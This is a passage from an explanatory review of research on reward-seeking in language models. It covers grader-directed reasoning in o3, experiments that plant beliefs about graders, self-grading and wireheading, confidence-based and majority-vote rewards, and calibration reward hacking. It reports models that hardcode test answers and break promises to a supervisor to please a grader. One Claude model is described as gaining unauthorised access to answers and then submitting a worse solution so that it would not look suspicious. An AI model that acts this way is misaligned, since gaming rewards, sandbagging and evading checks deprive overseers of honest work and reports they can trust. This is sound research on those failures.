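By 2025, language models often cheated at programming tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of making it work. Turner argued that this didn't refute him, because a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about the number that a reward program returns. But he changed his mind about one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent begins reinforcement learning with no idea of reward, so other desires would form first. Language models have read about reward, and about AIs that try to maximise it, before reinforcement learning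 begins. In the candy example, they are like the child who knew about both predictors from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied what models write while they reason. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone scores or oversees a task when such reasoning isn't part of the task's own story. According to OpenAI, metagaming increased in games and in tests of ability and alignment during part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable.

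A related experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, gave the model hints about what would earn reward that conflicted with its direct instructions. The model followed the hints more often as training went on. The released version of o3 scored lower than the two copies saved during training, and a comment on that experiment suggests that later safety training may be why.

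Newer models also reason about graders, the programs or models that score their output. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its answers. Anthropic also reports that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

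### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acts. In tests of two saved copies of o3, the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

One obvious way to test whether a model wants a high score or the thing scored is to tell it what the grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes. But capable models often recognise this as a test. One such model decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that.

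Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They wrote fictional articles, papers and textbook passages that described, for example, a grader that rewards one style of code and OpenAI leaders who prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference.

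For a style f, such as writing a loop in a compact form, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the leaders don't − rate of f when the leaders want f and the grader doesn't

The gap ranges from 100 percentage points, for a model that always follows the grader, to −100, for one that always follows the leaders. If the documents only make the model think about f more often, both rates rise and the effect cancels out of the gap. Other tests replace the leaders with users or with a fictional European regulation.

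They applied the method to copies of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training continued. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models favored one over the other only slightly, and this changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore made the models more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

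The clearest result concerns honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
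| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late copy had followed OpenAI's leaders, it would have broken more promises in the second condition than in the first. Telling it that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little. The resulting 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, presumably because it already behaved as if the grader rewarded finished tasks. When it was told that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

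To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

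### What following the grader reveals about motive

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader cause some of the models' behaviour. That is stronger evidence than a transcript in which a model mentions reward, but it is consistent with several motives. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that training won't change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate these two motives, because both produce the same behaviour while a grader is present.

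A model might also have no such goal and have learned to do whatever seems to be expected. In a 2026 dispute under the post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one side argues that Anthropic's Opus models look more like they are obeying an overpowering urge than trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge. As evidence, that side says it is nearly impossible to get Opus to act on a consequence that would matter to a model with either goal, even when someone points it out. The other side replies that the experiments with changed beliefs show models adapting to what they think the grader wants. Both could be right about different models, and a learned urge to please the grader would also produce a large grader gap.

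The experiments also don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the programming tests, the code works in either style, so the model loses nothing by following the grader. In the honesty test, the late copy broke its promise in order to finish the task, and a model that cared only about finishing tasks might have done the same. But such a model wouldn't have become honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, so the 9 per cent result is better evidence of reward-seeking than the 87 per cent result.

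The closest thing to Turner's choice is a single transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example. A user asked a late copy of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Under Turner's 2025 criteria, a model counts as a reward optimizer only if it chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time on many kinds of task and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

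The motives would matter most if the grader were gone. A model that wants approval for its own sake would have nothing left to pursue, and its behaviour could be hard to predict. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal could then pursue that goal openly. To tell these models apart, researchers would have to convince them that nobody is grading, and o3's tendency to look for hidden graders makes that difficult.

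## When the agent supplies its own reward

In the experiments with o3, a grader outside the model set the reward, and the model could only guess what would score well. Developers sometimes let the model grade its own work. Its grade is then both a forecast of how good the work is and the reward it trains on. Suppose the cleaning robot reports how many square metres it has cleaned and receives that number as its reward. If it cleans 25 and reports 60, it receives 60, so the prediction gap is zero and the reward gap is 35. Further training won't lower the report, because nothing compares it with the area the robot actually cleaned.

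### A model that marks its own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) starts with a short proof that cheating is the best policy for an agent that supplies its own reward. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, available in every state, manipulates the measurement and always brings an average reward of 1. Honest actions bring at most r on average, where r is below 1.

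An agent that always cheats receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that acts honestly once, and as well as possible afterwards, receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

which is above zero for any discount factor. If honest work earns 0.2, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.8. Ring and Orseau's agent needed some confidence that its delusion box worked, but here the cheat is certain to work, so there is no threshold to pass.

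A language model that grades its own answers can cheat by writing any answer and grading it 1. Nonsense graded 1 earns the same reward as a good answer graded 1, so the reward no longer depends on the answer and gives the model no incentive to write either well or badly.

Africa and Ting tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

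| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controls. When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

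Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. The Selfgrade figure is a reward gap because the grade was the reward, while the Honest figure is closer to a prediction gap because the grade was only a forecast of an outside score. Nothing in the Honest condition rewarded accurate grades, so training didn't push them toward accuracy. Some of the 0.55 may also come from a mismatch of scales. The outside score for summaries, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different words scores low.

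Inflation was smaller on the clearer tasks. In the Selfgrade condition it was about 0.20 for film reviews, and in the Honest condition it was close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a model's expected reward from honest work is lower on an ambiguous task, so the certain reward for a high grade compares more favorably early in training.

Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right. It could probably already do much of the arithmetic, and nothing in training seems to have removed the skill. Africa and Ting offer a more complicated explanation, that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up, but right answers earned nothing extra in that condition.

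The study covers two models, three tasks and a very easy form of tampering, which is writing down a high number. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation. Africa and Ting doubt this would be enough for a model that knows people read its grades, because the model might inflate them to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Many researchers train models on some form of self-assessment, because correct answers are expensive to collect and sometimes unknown. These forms are subtler than letting a model write its own reward as a number, which few developers would do.

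Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used a model's confidence as its only reward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward for an answer of T tokens is

R = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. This is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with its sign reversed. If the model is split evenly between two tokens, that position contributes −0.69 to the sum. If it gives one of them 99 per cent, the position contributes −0.06.

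Rewarding a model for its own confidence can work because, when it reasons through the same question several times, it tends to be more confident in its correct answers. The reward then makes the better chains of reasoning more common, although the model has learned no new facts. The link between confidence and accuracy was strongest in the last few tokens, where the model states its answer.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 76 to 82 per cent on a set of 500 maths problems, and from 11 to 27 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition. Models often lose marks by putting the answer in the wrong format, so the researchers also trained a model that got reward only for correct formatting. It scored 77 per cent on the 500 problems and 16 per cent on the AIME.

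On all but one benchmark, the models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. The exception was a benchmark of school word problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly improved, but a Mistral model's score rose from 38 to 49 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when trained with the format reward. So the gains can carry over to new questions.

A model can also assess its own answers by whether they agree. It answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, with 32 answers to each question. On two of three training sets, it did about as well on new tests as a model trained with the true answers.

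On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By the end, the model answered nearly every question with a string of more or less random tokens followed by the same final answer. Always giving the same answer maximizes this reward because the model's answers then always agree with each other.

### How a majority hardens

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how agreement feeds on itself. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability p, and training includes a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from the current model. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new probability would be

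p′ = p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/λ). Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent. With λ at 1, the wrong answer rises to 64 per cent after one round, then to 83, 93 and 97 per cent, and the right one falls to about 1 per cent after four rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but in the same direction. If the leading answer had been right, the same formula would have made the model almost always right.

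He et al. trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for being confident. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start. On a set of about 17,000 problems, they tried five rewards derived from the model itself, and all five improved performance at first but hurt it later. The best settings only delayed the collapse in performance to about step 1,000.

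The rewards fail in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives longer answers a lower reward, so it produced answers that were far too short. Averaging the entropy, as Prabhudesai and colleagues do, can reward padding, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting degraded more slowly.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence rewards improved most untuned models for only about 20 training steps, and that longer training could leave them worse than before. The models used words that mark a change of mind, such as "but" and "wait", less often. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, not from better reasoning. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

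That last result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose models were all tuned. The size of the training set may explain part of the difference. Prabhudesai and colleagues often trained on fewer than a hundred questions, while Zhang and colleagues used 7,500. In experiments by He and colleagues, training did not collapse within 600 steps with 128 questions or fewer, but it did with 512 or more. A small training set does not guarantee improvement, though. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that majority voting on the AIME questions quickly raised agreement without raising accuracy.

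When He and colleagues trained the model to agree with itself on 32 questions, chosen because its majority answer to them was nearly always wrong, its scores on other tests went up. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for such results in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the changes calculated from many questions and applies the total to the whole model. Less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from the others.

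Wrong votes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while right votes share a direction and add up. In one batch, the combined step improved the expected score on 82 per cent of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. Flipping each true label at random with probability ε multiplies the average step by 1 − 2ε. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the average step is 0.4 times as long but points the same way.

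When the researchers flipped the same share of labels by a common rule, marking long correct answers wrong and short incorrect ones right, the direction was lost. As with reward models, random errors slow learning, while errors that follow a common rule misdirect it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect self-made labels to fail on widely held misconceptions, or when a model returns to the same questions until its errors build up. Their result holds for single steps, and training with true answers still gave better final results.

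One remedy for the collapse is a bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that such a bonus, if it treats all answers alike, can keep the right answer among the model's samples but can't overturn a wrong majority. In the paper's test on maths problems, this kind of bonus prevented collapse and kept more right answers available, but a single answer was less likely to be right than under plain majority voting.

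A better remedy is to use a task where checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target, check their own solutions, and train on those judgments. Around step 200 the judgments became less accurate as the model exploited its own checking, but they recovered, and the true score kept rising. The model still supplied its own reward, but it could check its solutions with simple arithmetic.

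### Getting a model to state its confidence honestly

Developers may also want a model to report its confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and an outside checker marks the answer right or wrong. The reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how a model can make its confidence perfectly accurate by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of zero. They call this confidence reward hacking. The forecaster in the hospital example did much the same when it made deaths easier to predict.

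One family of rewards, which they call Brier-k, pays 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one. The plain Brier score pays −(1 − c)² and −c², with nothing extra for being right. The table gives the average reward for a model that tries its best and reports its confidence honestly:

| Chance of being right | Brier score | Brier-2 | Brier-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
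| 70% | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Wrong on purpose, confidence near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving up always benefits the model under the plain Brier score and never does under Brier-1. Under Brier-2, it benefits the model on any question the model has less than an even chance of getting right.

Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme is safe from this kind of hacking exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

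where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two rewards change with confidence. The first condition makes the model's true chance of being right the best confidence to report. Given that, a small rise in the chance of being right changes the expected reward in proportion to f − g. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so it's enough to check it at the bottom of the scale. For Brier-k it is 1 − k there, which is why k can't exceed 1.

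They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions about short texts, some of which they had removed. When only correctness counted, the model answered 21 per cent of the hardest questions correctly. With Brier-1 it answered 20 per cent correctly, and with Brier-2 it answered 10 per cent. On the easiest questions, Brier-2 lowered accuracy only from 63 to 53 per cent, so the model was giving up mainly where it predicted it would fail. Brier-2 reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but made hardly any difference on another.

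These guarantees depend on the outside checker. If the model graded its own answers, it could report full confidence in every answer, mark each one correct, and receive the maximum Brier-1 reward of 1 each time.

### A reward with a ceiling

In all these cases, the model can get more reward by cheating. A designer might therefore cap the reward an agent can get from its own signal, so that cheating isn't worth giving up the task. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a signal modelled loosely on hunger.

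The agent lives in a small grid world where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent satisfies it. The total drive D is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each step pays the reduction in drive:

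reward = D before the step − D after the step

Over a run, this signal adds up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Drive can't fall below zero, so no behaviour can get more than 0.75 from the signal in total. Reaching the goal gives a further reward of up to 1, which is larger for faster runs.

Metoyer then gave the agent a button that sets all three needs to zero. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, they solved the task in all 20 runs without the button and in none with it.

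The trained agents earned about 0.7, and they would have earned more by reaching the goal. An agent can press the button at the start, walk to the goal in about 17 steps and collect roughly 1.7 in total. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts, and on every one the best route that included the goal used the button once or twice and earned at least 1.46 after discounting.

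Here a perfect planner would tamper a little and still do the job, so the failure comes from how PPO learns, not from which behaviour earns the most reward. In Africa and Ting's proof, by contrast, the best possible agent cheats, and in Majha and colleagues' grids, the agents that planned further ahead corrupted their reward.

The agents chose almost at random, and in some settings they pressed the button less often than random choice would, so they hadn't become addicted to it either. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one run in six. Of 77 agents that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. The other 70 had found the goal by chance and never learned from it.

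Without the button, the satisfaction signal was useful. In one setting, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with the signal added, and in 1 of 20 with both the signal and the button. Metoyer then charged for each press in that setting:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
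| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per press would rescue only about 3 runs in 20. A rough calculation shows why it might rescue more. An agent that presses on 6 per cent of steps waits about 16 steps between presses. Each need grows by 1/160 a step in this setting, so all three reach at most 0.1, and a press then relieves a drive of at most 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A penalty of 0.1 is larger than that relief and makes the press a net loss, but a penalty of 0.01 usually doesn't.

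### Why the learner drifts

Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that an agent acting at random presses the button about one step in seven, so it already collects most of the 0.75. Relief is immediate and frequent, while the agent rarely reaches the goal, so it mostly learns about when to press. The experiments used two small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which matters for agents that ended up acting almost at random.

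Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar failure in language models and traced its cause. The models did household tasks in a text-based game. They earned a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for getting better at predicting the next observation. As with the needs, the bonuses cancel over a run, so they could add at most 0.1. Still, every training run that kept the bonus under the standard training method ended with almost perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that dislikes surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

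The standard method, GRPO, takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the attempts fail, their rewards differ mainly in the bonus. Suppose four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. GRPO turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values it would give for bonuses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Making the bonus smaller therefore doesn't help, and the models collapsed at all three bonus sizes Wang tried. When Wang removed only the division, the models did as well as those with no bonus.

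PPO as Metoyer used it also rescales its learning signal, so the same thing may have happened there. When he turned the rescaling off, the agents with the button still failed. But agents that had only the task reward never learned to reach the goal either, so the test can't separate the two explanations.
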